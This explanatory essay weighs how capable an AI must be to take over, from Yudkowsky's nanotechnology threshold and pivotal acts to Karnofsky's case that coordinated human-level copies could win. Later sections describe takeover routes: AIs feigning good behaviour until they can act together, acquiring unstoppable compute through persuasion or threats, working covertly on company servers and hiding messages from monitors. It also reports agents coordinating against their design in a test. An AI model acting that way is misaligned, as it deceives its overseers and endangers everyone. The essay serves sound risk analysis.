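# How capable an AI must be to threaten humanity: the nanotechnology threshold and the limits of intelligence

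## What a capability threshold is and where the nanotechnology example came from

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI becomes dangerous in a specified way. Some thresholds concern limited harms, such as helping an amateur commit fraud. The most serious is the level at which an AI could end human control over the future or end human life.

One well-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has worked on the subject since the 1990s and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks an AI is dangerous enough to kill everyone once it can design a nanosystem, a working set of molecule-sized machines that can manufacture things and, in most versions, copy themselves. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could.

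A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A takeover happens when an AI, or many AIs together, gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the risk of takeover as the risk that an advanced AI is both misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. A capability threshold covers only the ability to overpower humanity. Both conditions are necessary for a takeover, since a very capable AI would not attempt one if it had good aims, and a weak AI with terrible aims would try and fail. Takeover also differs from extinction, because an AI in control might leave people alive.

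### Three claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "an AI that could design nanotechnology could destroy us." It can carry three different claims, and different evidence counts against each.

The threshold claim may mean that the ability is sufficient for any AI with hostile aims to take over, whatever else the AI lacks. A critic of this claim has to describe an AI that could draw up the plans and still lose, perhaps because nobody would build from them or because the machines needed years of testing. The claim therefore assumes that an AI able to design the machines can also find a way to get them built, which takes instruments, materials and hands.

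The threshold may instead mean that an AI cannot take over without the ability. That is false if even one other route would work. For example, an AI that could take over by hacking computers and persuading people would be a threat even if it knew nothing about molecular engineering.

The ability to build nanotechnology may instead only illustrate how much power is possible. On this reading, molecular machinery is a worked example of what the laws of physics allow a good enough designer to build, and a real AI might use something quite different, including something no human has thought of. A flaw in the example would then weaken the argument only to a limited extent, because a critic would still have to argue that nothing comparably powerful is possible.

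If physicists proved that such machines could never work, the claim of sufficiency would become empty, because no AI could meet its condition. The claim of necessity would then imply that no AI could ever take over. The illustration would only need a new example. The difference also affects safety testing, because a company that tests its AI for skill at nanosystem design and finds none can be reassured by that result only if the skill is necessary.

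### The ribosome and the assembler

Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery of molecular size that would build products with atomic precision. Living cells already contain similar machinery. The ribosome, which is nearly the same in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines, reads a strand of messenger RNA and links amino acids into a protein in the order the strand specifies. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the ribosome to a 3D printer that is universal, at least for the building blocks of life. The ribosome also contributes indirectly to other materials, such as bone, which cells make using proteins.

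Their other example is algae, which are solar-powered factories about a micron wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Self-copying machines are so important to the argument because a builder who can make the first one doesn't have to make the rest. A population that doubles daily grows about a billionfold in thirty days, as long as food and space last.

The proteins that ribosomes build, however, keep their folded shapes mostly through weak forces. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that these forces are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, and perhaps thousands of times weaker. Proponents of molecular nanotechnology would like to keep the ribosome's programmability but build with diamondoid, a stiff, strongly bonded material resembling diamond.

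That calls for a different sort of chemistry. titotal, a computational physicist who posts under that name, explains the difference in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Chemists normally put reactive ingredients into a liquid or gas and let them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and use mechanical force to bond it there. A factory that worked this way could build another factory, and so on. The ribosome shows that programmable molecular manufacturing is possible in water with one soft material, but not whether it's possible with a stiff one.

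### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

People usually trace the idea to "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom," a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. According to a summary by Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, Feynman described building objects atom by atom and said we had not done so because our hands and tools were too big.

In a calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares retell, he also allowed a hundred atoms for each bit and found that all the books ever written would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew this was a conservative estimate because DNA uses about fifty atoms per bit. The calculation is an early example of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a machine nobody can yet build could do. The estimate has held up well. A two-terabyte memory card now holds about one fifty-seventh of the information Feynman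 had in mind, in a somewhat larger space. But storing information is easier than assembling objects, and success at storage is fairly weak evidence about assembly.

In *Molecular engineering*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1981) suggested a way to build devices to complex atomic specifications, starting from biology. Researchers would first learn to design proteins, then use that skill to construct molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms precisely enough to build the devices.

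According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), Drexler was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers" by 1985. From 1986 he described the assembler in more detail, as something like an industrial robot that would hold reactive molecules and control exactly when and where they react. Freitas and Merkle compare it to the ribosome.

Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* quantified these ideas. For example, GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* cites the book's estimate that such machinery could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours). According to Zyvex, the book concludes that there is no known physical reason why people could not master the technology. That falls well short of a working design, and titotal reports that most scientists have been extremely skeptical of Drexler's plans for an assembler.

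### Nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's early writing

Over the late 1990s, Yudkowsky came to describe the designer of these machines as a superintelligence. In *Nanotechnology*, a message dated November 28, Yudkowsky (1996) told a nanotechnology enthusiast that technologies for enhancing intelligence were far more powerful than the material abundance the enthusiast was looking forward to. Yudkowsky thought the era of merely human minds would end before nanotechnology became familiar, but did not yet present either technology as a means to the other.

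In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) considered a "seed AI," a program able to rewrite its own code, and reasoned about its intelligence, the efficiency of its code and the computing power available to it. A more intelligent AI can make its code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. This process sustains itself if each gain produces another at least as large, but stalls if the gains shrink. Computing power stays roughly fixed until the AI is intelligent enough to improve computing technology, for instance by helping with manufacture at the molecular scale.

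On a page subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses," Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would stall somewhere short of human intelligence and then shoot past it. When its intelligence stopped rising, he wrote, the AI would be at a level "sufficient for rapid infrastructure," by which he mainly meant nanotechnology.

A year later, this idea had become much like a threshold. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named two "critical levels of intelligence": one at which the AI could take over leadership of the project that built it, and one at which it could create nanotechnology. He thought it very probable that an AI would reach both at almost the same time. He expected an AI with a modest laboratory to develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. He added that he was no expert in the field and could be "totally off base."

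Yudkowsky was describing an outcome he hoped for, which reads strangely now because the plan involved secret development, self-copying machines and sudden control of the whole planet. The machines would spread quietly over the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and then the new mind would reveal itself.

In those years, Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology in human hands. His January message *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed the most probable causes of human extinction as "grey goo," meaning runaway self-copying machines, and a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. He listed a seed AI under "our best hope."

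Yudkowsky also thought there was little time. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, quotes an essay, last updated in 1999, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010"; he believed Drexler's own rough figure was 2013. *The Plan to Singularity* set 2010 as the target date for the AI so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. As Garfinkel understands it, this race was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI.

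People on the mailing lists disagreed about which technology was worse. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, an August message, Yudkowsky (1999) held that AIs and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, but that an AI can have a conscience. He was answering a correspondent called den Otter, who thought a superintelligence far more formidable. Den Otter argued that goo was stupid and people could trick or avoid it, whereas a superintelligence would keep inventing new ways through their defenses. Yudkowsky's view today is much closer to den Otter's.

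Molecular manufacturing had not arrived by 2010. Garfinkel treats the forecast as one sign of a tendency toward overconfidence, but stresses that he deliberately picked poor predictions and that Yudkowsky was only about twenty. On his personal website, Yudkowsky calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete." His forecast was about human engineers, and he underestimated how hard they would find the task. That gives some reason to distrust his estimate that an AI would take a couple of days, since he was judging the difficulty of the same task, but it does not tell us how long a much better designer would take.

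### From the early texts to "AGI Ruin"

The nanotechnology example stayed in use as hopes for the technology changed. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI would improve, an exchange later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky suggested under questioning that once an AI had developed the relevant nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred billion billion, in little more than a week.

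Such stories became common enough on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, to irritate some readers. One of them, who had done a little materials science, complained in a post, *For FAI*, that phrases like "cracks protein folding" skipped over all the physics. The same reader asked why this one possible future got so much attention, which is a fair question for anyone who uses nanotechnology only as an illustration.

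The most quoted version of the nanotechnology example, "diamondoid bacteria", is recent. The earliest use of the phrase that titotal could find was a tweet from September 15, 2021. A search of the scientific literature turned up no uses, and titotal concluded that Yudkowsky had probably coined the phrase to make the machines seem more real.

The phrase reappeared in 2022 in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin," a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In its scenario, a hostile AI gets unwitting people to make the first molecular parts, and the resulting machines multiply, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. In 1999, AI was supposed to save humanity from nanotechnology, but here it uses nanotechnology as a weapon.

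Yudkowsky offered the story as an illustration, a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. He treated the ability to build a nanosystem, together with some way of getting it built, as sufficient but not necessary for lethal danger. The same list includes other abilities he thinks would be enough, such as creating a smarter successor on hacked computers or understanding people well enough to operate them like machinery.

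### Where the danger might begin

There are four main answers to the question of how able an AI must be:

- The danger begins at about the level of nanosystem design. An AI that good at engineering would also find a way to get its designs built, and people would have no defense ready.
- It begins lower down. An AI could take over with persuasion, computer intrusion or weapons of kinds that already exist, and a great many AIs working together might manage it without any one of them being a superintelligence.
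- It begins higher up, or needs something besides intelligence. Turning a design into a weapon takes experiments, equipment and time, and people who notice what is happening can refuse to help.
- It begins at no fixed level. The same AI might be harmless in a closed laboratory and dangerous in charge of an army's computers, so the answer depends on what people connect it to and how well they have prepared.

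## The case for nanosystem design as the mark of a dangerous AI

"AGI Ruin" is a list of forty-three numbered points, most of them about alignment, the problem of giving an AI aims that are safe for people. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can reason about almost any subject, as people can.

Yudkowsky would settle for an AI that carried out one world-saving feat of engineering with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible, and guesses that people could build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He worries that they have no such textbook and will get only one attempt.

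Nanotechnology serves three purposes in the list. In point 2 it is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and in point 3 it is an example of the level at which mistakes become fatal. In points 6, 7 and 11 it stands for the ability an AI would need to protect the world from other AIs. An objection to one of these uses may not apply to the others.

### A lower bound on what a superintelligence could do

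In point 2, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent AI with a moderate means of influencing the world, such as an internet connection, would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. His example is the nanotechnology story, which he calls a lower bound because a superintelligence could do at least that much, and would do something better if it found it.

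The bound is also cautious in its details. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Drexler chose designs that he could analyze easily, even where better ones seemed likely. The computers in *Nanosystems* work by moving diamond rods because, in 1992, mechanical computers were easier to analyze than electronic ones. Four years later, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated that a more ambitious design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, although their analysis was less conservative.

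Even by Drexler's cautious estimates, the tiny factories would double in number every hour. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI with a lead of only a few months could plausibly destroy all its competitors, human or artificial.

The condition about human infrastructure matters because an AI runs on computers that people repair and supply with electricity. If it killed everyone with an ordinary weapon, its computers would soon stop. Machines that copy themselves and build power plants would remove that problem, so the nanosystem matters to the argument at least as much for replacing people as for killing them. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, a forum post critical of Yudkowsky, argues that as long as an AI can't replace the people it depends on, it may behave safely even if its final aims are bad, and researchers can go on correcting it or shut it down.

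In August 2022, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reported what eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, thought of each of Yudkowsky's points. Point 2 was among those they agreed with most. One of them thought an AI could probably take over just by giving written advice to many people who tended to defer to it, but doubted that it would happen in the way Yudkowsky describes. Another remarked that the claim depended heavily on the words "sufficiently high". That is a fair complaint, because if someone describes an AI that would fail to take over, Yudkowsky can always reply that it wasn't intelligent enough. Point 2 may well be true, but it doesn't specify how much intelligence is enough.

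### Where the first critical try begins

Point 3 comes closer to specifying a level of capability. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Researchers can learn from their failures until then, but if they get alignment wrong on that try, nobody survives to fix it.

The problem arises even if alignment is fairly easy. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, another forum post, describes a hypothetical company whose AI is slightly too weak to kill everyone. The company finds and fixes the AI's faults, then builds a superintelligence. The old methods fail on the new AI, and although a little tinkering would fix them, nobody gets the chance. Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this difficulty to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions in tests before the spacecraft reaches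 the Martian atmosphere. If the lander crashes, though, the space agency can pay for another one.

One of the DeepMind researchers pointed out that point 3 is a truism if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction. To avoid the truism, Yudkowsky has to say independently which AIs are dangerous, and he gives five examples:

- an AI that can build a nanosystem and has permission to build one;
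- an AI that can build a nanosystem, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to put the ingredients together;
- an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks;
- an AI that can operate people as if they were machinery, and has any two-way contact with them;
- an AI that can improve itself until it is able to pay someone to assemble a nanosystem or to operate people like machinery.

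He ends the list with "etcetera." Any one of these would be enough, which is why building a nanosystem is not a necessary condition. Suppose, as a simplification, that we could measure ability on a single scale, and that the first example became possible at level *t*₁, the second at *t*₂ and so on. The danger would then begin at the lowest of these levels:

*t* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄, *t*₅, …)

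If Yudkowsky is right that the ability to design nanosystems is enough to make an AI dangerous, then *t*, the level of capability at which the danger begins, is no higher than the level needed to design them. If someone showed that nanosystems were much harder to design than he thinks, *t*₁ and *t*₂ would rise, but *t* would not change if operating people like machinery were easier.

However, the single scale doesn't account for access, and each example depends on access as well as ability. An AI with permission to build a nanosystem doesn't need to be good at hacking or hiring people. Whether an AI is past the critical point might therefore depend on how much access its laboratory gives it.

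The five examples are also less independent than they look. Building a smarter successor and self-improvement are dangerous only because of what the resulting AI could do. The only direct means of harm Yudkowsky names are building a nanosystem and operating people like machinery. If molecular machines turned out to be impossible, his case would rest on manipulation and on whatever the "etcetera" covers.

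### The level needed for a pivotal act

Someone might hope to avoid the critical try altogether by building only weak AIs. Yudkowsky's reply is his argument about pivotal acts, which he spreads over several points:

1. About two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. Agreements among the powerful to hold back only delay this, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stops everywhere.
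2. Building a harmless AI does not stop anyone else from building a deadly one. A sponge, he remarks, is harmless too.
3. Somebody must therefore use an AI for a pivotal act, a single action large enough to prevent everyone else from building a world-destroying AI.
4. People don't know how to do anything of that size now. The AI would have to find a way that they could not have found themselves.
5. An AI able to do that would also be able to kill everyone, because methods that solve the problems we want solved also work on other problems. Yudkowsky compares this to driving: nobody can learn to drive red cars without also learning to drive blue ones.

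His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs," the chips on which companies train and run AI. Tiny machines would have to find and burn these chips across the world. He does not recommend this, and says it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act would take. Nanotechnology is used here as a rough measure of the ability required.

Point 11 adds that an AI becomes skilled through a very large number of practice attempts, and that a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would cost too much. The AI would have to practice on cheap, safe tasks and then apply what it learned to a very different one. Its good behavior would also have to carry over, and nobody could check that in advance under the same conditions.

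Yudkowsky also picks an engineering problem because he thinks humanity's chances of survival would be better, though still poor, with an AI that thought only about nanotechnology and one use of it, never about its programmers or other minds. An alarm could then go off if the AI started to think about minds. He considers this safer than having several AIs watch one another for deceit, since those AIs would have to think about deception all the time.

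### Whether a weaker AI could do the job

The argument depends on whether any AI that could end the danger from other AIs could also kill everyone. Yudkowsky holds that it could. If he is wrong, there is a range of ability in which an AI could end that danger but could not yet kill everyone.

He is surely right about his own example. Anyone who could make machines that find and destroy chips all over the world could also make machines that attack people. But this follows from the choice of nanotechnology as the pivotal act, and it doesn't show that every other way of ending the danger would take an equally powerful AI.

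His more general argument is that if a weak act were enough, people could carry it out today. This shows that the AI must supply something people lack, but that may be time or money rather than a kind of insight that would also make the AI lethal. For example, people already know how to check the software behind the world's important computers for security flaws. They can't check all of it at once, but a large number of quite ordinary AIs perhaps could.

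Carlsmith (2025) develops this possibility in *AI for AI safety*, describing a "sweet spot" in which AIs can greatly improve our ability to handle the risk but cannot take over, given the precautions in place. Such AIs might do alignment research, strengthen computer security, watch for rogue AIs, or help countries negotiate and verify agreements. Many people and AIs would contribute, and no single contribution would have to be dramatic. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts." Better precautions would widen the sweet spot by raising the level of ability an AI needs to take over.

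The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already called an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. His main objection, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), is to the order of events. Training selects for AIs that do impressive things, so he expects AIs that can do slightly less impressive things to exist before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology. Those earlier AIs would already have either transformed research or killed us in "more boring ways."

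He also answers point 11. He expects early AIs to take on large technological projects as human organizations do, by dividing them into smaller tasks with quick feedback and combining the results. No AI would then have to go straight from safe practice problems to building nanotechnology on its own.

Yudkowsky also argues that people could not verify a plan for a pivotal act, because an AI whose plans they fully understood would be weaker than they are. Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. How much that helps probably depends on what is being checked. A mathematical proof can be hard to find and easy to check, but it's much less clear how anyone would check a design for self-copying machines without building some.

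The DeepMind researchers disagreed with point 6, that a pivotal act is necessary, more than with almost anything else in the list. They accepted that something has to end the period of danger, but not that a few people must do it in a single action. They were divided over point 7, that no weak pivotal act exists. Some agreed only if a pivotal act means a single, powerful, decisive action. Others thought that fairly limited AIs could help people cooperate. They were eight colleagues at one company, so the counts mean little, but their comments show how much agreement with these points depends on the definition of a pivotal act.

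Yudkowsky's side has good replies. Many small improvements would still have to add up to something that stops the most reckless developer, and better public debate would not stop them. An AI that could solve alignment would understand AIs very well, so it might be close to being able to design a dangerous successor. Even if there is a range of capability in which AIs are both safe and useful, competing companies may quickly build AIs that exceed it.

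Carlsmith doubts that we can count on such a range, and especially that it would last long, because AIs good enough to transform safety research could probably also speed up the development of more powerful AIs. Christiano also expects little time to pass between weak AIs and very strong ones.

The argument that a useful AI would also be lethal is therefore convincing if the AI is needed for a single decisive act, but unproven if it is needed for a long series of modest ones. There is some evidence that AIs can give modest help early. Carlsmith notes that they already label the internal parts of other AIs and monitor those AIs' reasoning for signs of cheating. Nobody knows whether such help can grow enough in time to make a decisive act unnecessary.

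### Bensinger's mark: science at the human level

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, proposed "STEM-level AGI" (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) as a mark that does not mention molecular machines. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) is built around this concept and responds to the philosopher David Chalmers's request for a standard statement of the argument with explicit premises. A STEM-level AGI has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as people do. It might still know no physics, just as an intelligent person might never have studied it.

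Bensinger admits that "basic mental machinery" is vague and offers a more practical test. An AI passes if it can match a smart human across all the work that scientists do in one hard science. He expects an AI that good to be able to learn the other sciences too, and thinks this is the level at which AI could cause our extinction. In 2023, he did not think GPT-4 had reached it.

An AI only as good as a human scientist would not obviously threaten anyone, since the world already has many human scientists. Bensinger therefore adds a premise he calls High Early Capabilities. He expects developers to make early STEM-level AIs capable enough to understand their situation and kill everyone, unless there is a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination. "Early" means within five years of when a developer correctly sees that it can build such an AI within a year. He also finds a window of three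 months or a year plausible instead of five years.

Bensinger treats human-level science as the mark of a dangerous AI. This assumes nothing about nanotechnology, but it does assume that AI will become dangerous soon after reaching that level. He names three ways this part of his argument could fail: STEM-level AGI may be impossible, there may be no way to take over the world by being intelligent, or the early AIs may not be intelligent enough to do it. He also acknowledges that MIRI had never written out its full case for expecting these AIs to be very powerful.

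MIRI closely connects the two marks. Bensinger describes the ability to build nanotechnology as roughly what it would take to halt the spread of AGI indefinitely. He also quotes Soares's view that the only hard part of building nanomachines is very likely the thinking, because ribosomes already exist and anyone who mastered protein folding well enough could use them.

Soares argues that the danger might arrive suddenly. Someone who gets ninety percent of the way to understanding how a nanomachine would behave probably ends up with a machine that doesn't work at all, rather than one that works ninety percent as well. He also says he could do things with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. If nanosystem design is like this, an AI's skill could rise steadily for a long time without producing a working design, and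 then a small further gain would be enough to produce one. Christiano's picture of a large project made up of small, separately tested tasks suggests more gradual progress, since partial skill would be visible and useful throughout.

Yudkowsky gives another reason for treating nanosystem design as a warning sign in a passage that Bensinger quotes. He argues that inventing nanotechnology takes deep thought, because the inventor has to drop old assumptions, find new ways to represent a problem and work out which questions to ask, in areas where learning by practice is impractical. He asks why an AI that could do this would fail to notice that humans exist, or that it does. On this view, the skill matters partly as evidence of a general ability to reason.

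That seems reasonable for an AI that invents the whole technology, but narrower tools can do parts of the work. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that had occupied biologists for decades, and nobody thinks it knows that humans exist. The more of the work such tools can do, the less we can infer from the finished design about the mind of the AI that put it together.

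### How Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives nanotechnology a smaller role. Its second part tells the story of an AI named Sable taking over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the online supplement that they deliberately gave Sable no general-purpose ability to manufacture with atomic precision, whether through ribosomes or mechanosynthesis. They add on the website's *Part II* page that they meant Sable's expansion to be an especially slow and comprehensible example among the plausible ones.

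Their best guess is still that a superintelligence could work out how to build something like Drexler's machines. They write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument," because humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology gave the AI an immediate win. They also think a superintelligence might skip nanotechnology for something faster.

At the end of the story, in chapter 9, a superintelligence does invent tiny molecular machines, along with artificial ribosomes, as it pushes its technology toward the limits of physics. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call these technologies speculative and say that it doesn't matter exactly how close to those limits an AI could get.

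This is mostly a change of emphasis, since Yudkowsky had already listed other routes in 2022. It protects the argument from critics who think molecular machines won't work, but it also makes the book less specific about how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies the book's first explicit premise as the claim that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Someone can accept that premise without knowing whether a much less capable AI could do the same.

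According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Answering the last two would require the kind of threshold that the nanosystem example was supposed to provide.

### What the nanosystem mark assumes

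For the ability to design a nanosystem to make a hostile AI lethal, four things must all be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 40%. They are not really independent, because a more capable AI might need fewer experiments and leave people less time to react.

1. **The machines are possible.** The laws of physics and chemistry must allow machines that build with atomic precision, copy themselves and keep working outside a carefully controlled laboratory. Many scientists doubt that they allow the kind Drexler proposed.

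2. **An AI can design them mostly by thinking.** Yudkowsky and Soares think that it can, and they don't expect the testing to take very long. Yudkowsky recalls critics who once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and notes that fewer people have said so since AlphaFold 2. That success answers one objection, but a working factory would also need parts that fit together, move and survive contact with their surroundings. If an AI had to learn about these things through years of experiments, the ability to think up a design would not be enough.

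3. **Ability can rise far enough above the human level.** Engineers have had *Nanosystems* since 1992 and have not built the machines it describes, so an AI would have to be much better than they are, or much faster. Yudkowsky's first point is that nothing holds AI at the human level. His example is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Go has simple and fully known rules, however, and AlphaZero could play as many games as it liked at almost no cost.

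4. **Nobody stops the project in time.** An AI with a finished design still needs someone or something to make the first parts. The people who handle its orders, the company running it, governments and other AIs would all have to miss what was happening or fail to act on it. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI company to take over the world in secret and how strongly governments would respond. An AI acting alone would face many of the same obstacles, unless it could get from the design to working machines before anyone understood what it was doing.

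## The case that a less capable AI would already be dangerous

Groups of people have used numbers, money, weapons and allies to seize whole countries without being much cleverer than the people they defeated. If AIs could do the same to humanity, they would become dangerous well before they could design nanosystems, and a takeover would require neither new physics nor a superintelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes, that AIs could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He thinks a superintelligence could probably win with better plans and weapons, but he asks readers to suppose instead that AIs have roughly human abilities, work together and, for some reason, want to overthrow humanity. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us.

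### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that has just trained a human-level AI therefore already has the computers to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky based his figures on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing it would take to create an AI able to transform the world, and how much to run it. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetical operations) and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second it ran:

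10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 32 million seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work. The company could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google, over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training had taken four months, the same computers could run nearly a billion copies at once.

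Karnofsky expects the number of copies to grow from there. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on each computer.

The number of copies depends only on the ratio between the computing used to train the AI and the computing needed to run it. An AI that took ten times as much computing to run would have 30 million copies instead of 300 million. Karnofsky's figure for running the AI is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, but well within the report's range of error. His figure for training is about ten times the computing that the report expected to be available in 2036. He chose figures to fit an AI that arrives fairly early, and he says that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies.

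### How many copies today's computers could run

Estimates for the computers that exist now are much lower. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) compares how much text OpenAI's models process in a day with how much a person gets through by reading, thinking and writing. One Epoch AI figure from this work is about 7 million digital workers, but the abstract puts OpenAI's capacity in the tens of millions. In both cases, the AIs count as workers only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

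*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on the personal website 01.me, estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million AI workers in early 2026. The estimate assumes that each works a forty-hour week and that half the capacity is kept in reserve for busy periods, so it could be several times too low for AIs that run around the clock. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2024 could do the work of about 8 million people, compared with a billion human knowledge workers.

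These figures are rough, and they cover either one company or everyone. But all are far below Karnofsky's 300 million, mainly because he imagined a company with far more computing power. A few million workers would match the population of a small country, and small countries don't usually threaten the rest of the world.

The gap could close quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed near-future scenario, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times human thinking speed. They would do as much thinking as 50 million people while using only 6% of the company's computing power. Using all of it would raise the total to more than 800 million. However, the forecast depends on large gains in efficiency, and its AIs are superintelligent, whereas Karnofsky's are only as able as people.

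The number of copies also depends on how the first human-level AI works. *Counting AGIs* points out that if it is expensive to run, there may be so few copies that the world hardly changes at first. If it is cheap, there could be hundreds of millions. A hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling the US workforce.

### What copies could gain by working together

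Humans would still outnumber the AIs for some time, so the argument relies on the AIs being both numerous and better than people at acting together.

A human organization spends much of its effort training newcomers one by one and managing members who disagree, compete for promotion, leave and give away secrets. Copies of one AI would all start with the same knowledge, and if one learned something useful, a developer could copy the improved version. If the copies also had the same aims, they would not have to pay or watch one another. A million of them could then carry out a plan that would fail among a million people of equal talent, even though none of the copies was brilliant.

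Karnofsky compares such AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about them, even though they could never touch anything on Earth.

He expects the AIs to behave well at first, because they would become numerous by being useful. Rebels in a civil war also tend to avoid doomed isolated attacks and wait until they can act together. The AIs would then need computers that nobody could switch off. They might use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to rent property for them, or work in secret on a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs.

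He thinks keeping AIs scarce would not remove the danger. If people used only a small part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, a single escaped AI could take over or rent some of the rest and run copies of itself there. He also doubts that rival AIs would keep each other in check. If AIs everywhere sided with one another against people, the number of companies that owned them would make no difference.

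Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs coordinate is a very large one. A footnote on how they would do it suggests that they could email each other. Some AIs have already coordinated without permission. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents shared information and divided up tasks during a security test in July 2026, although the company had designed them to work in isolation.

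But sharing information is much easier than sharing a goal. Two copies of the same chess program will play to beat each other. If each copy of an AI mainly wants to do well at its own task, it has little reason to risk anything for a copy with a different task, and even less reason to help another company's AI. Millions of conspiring copies would also have to hide their messages from monitoring, and a single copy could ruin the plan by reporting it.

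Another weakness of copies is that they all make the same mistakes. A trick that fools one will probably fool the rest, and people who catch one misbehaving can test the others for the same fault.

Early AIs may also have gaps in their abilities that more copies can't fill. If they can do only ninety-five of a plan's hundred steps, a million more copies won't help with the other five. Karnofsky's argument is therefore much stronger for the AIs he assumes, which can do almost anything a person can do from a computer, than for AIs that match people only on most tasks.

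### Christiano's "more boring ways"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano predicts that before any AI could defeat us with nanotechnology, AIs would either kill us in "more boring ways" or transform research. If duller methods are enough to kill everyone, the danger begins at a lower level of capability than designing nanosystems requires, and a company that watches only for skill at molecular engineering will miss it. If earlier AIs transform research instead, the AI that can design a nanosystem will arrive in a world with better technology and defenses, and perhaps a better understanding of alignment. Christiano expects that AIs able to double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research.

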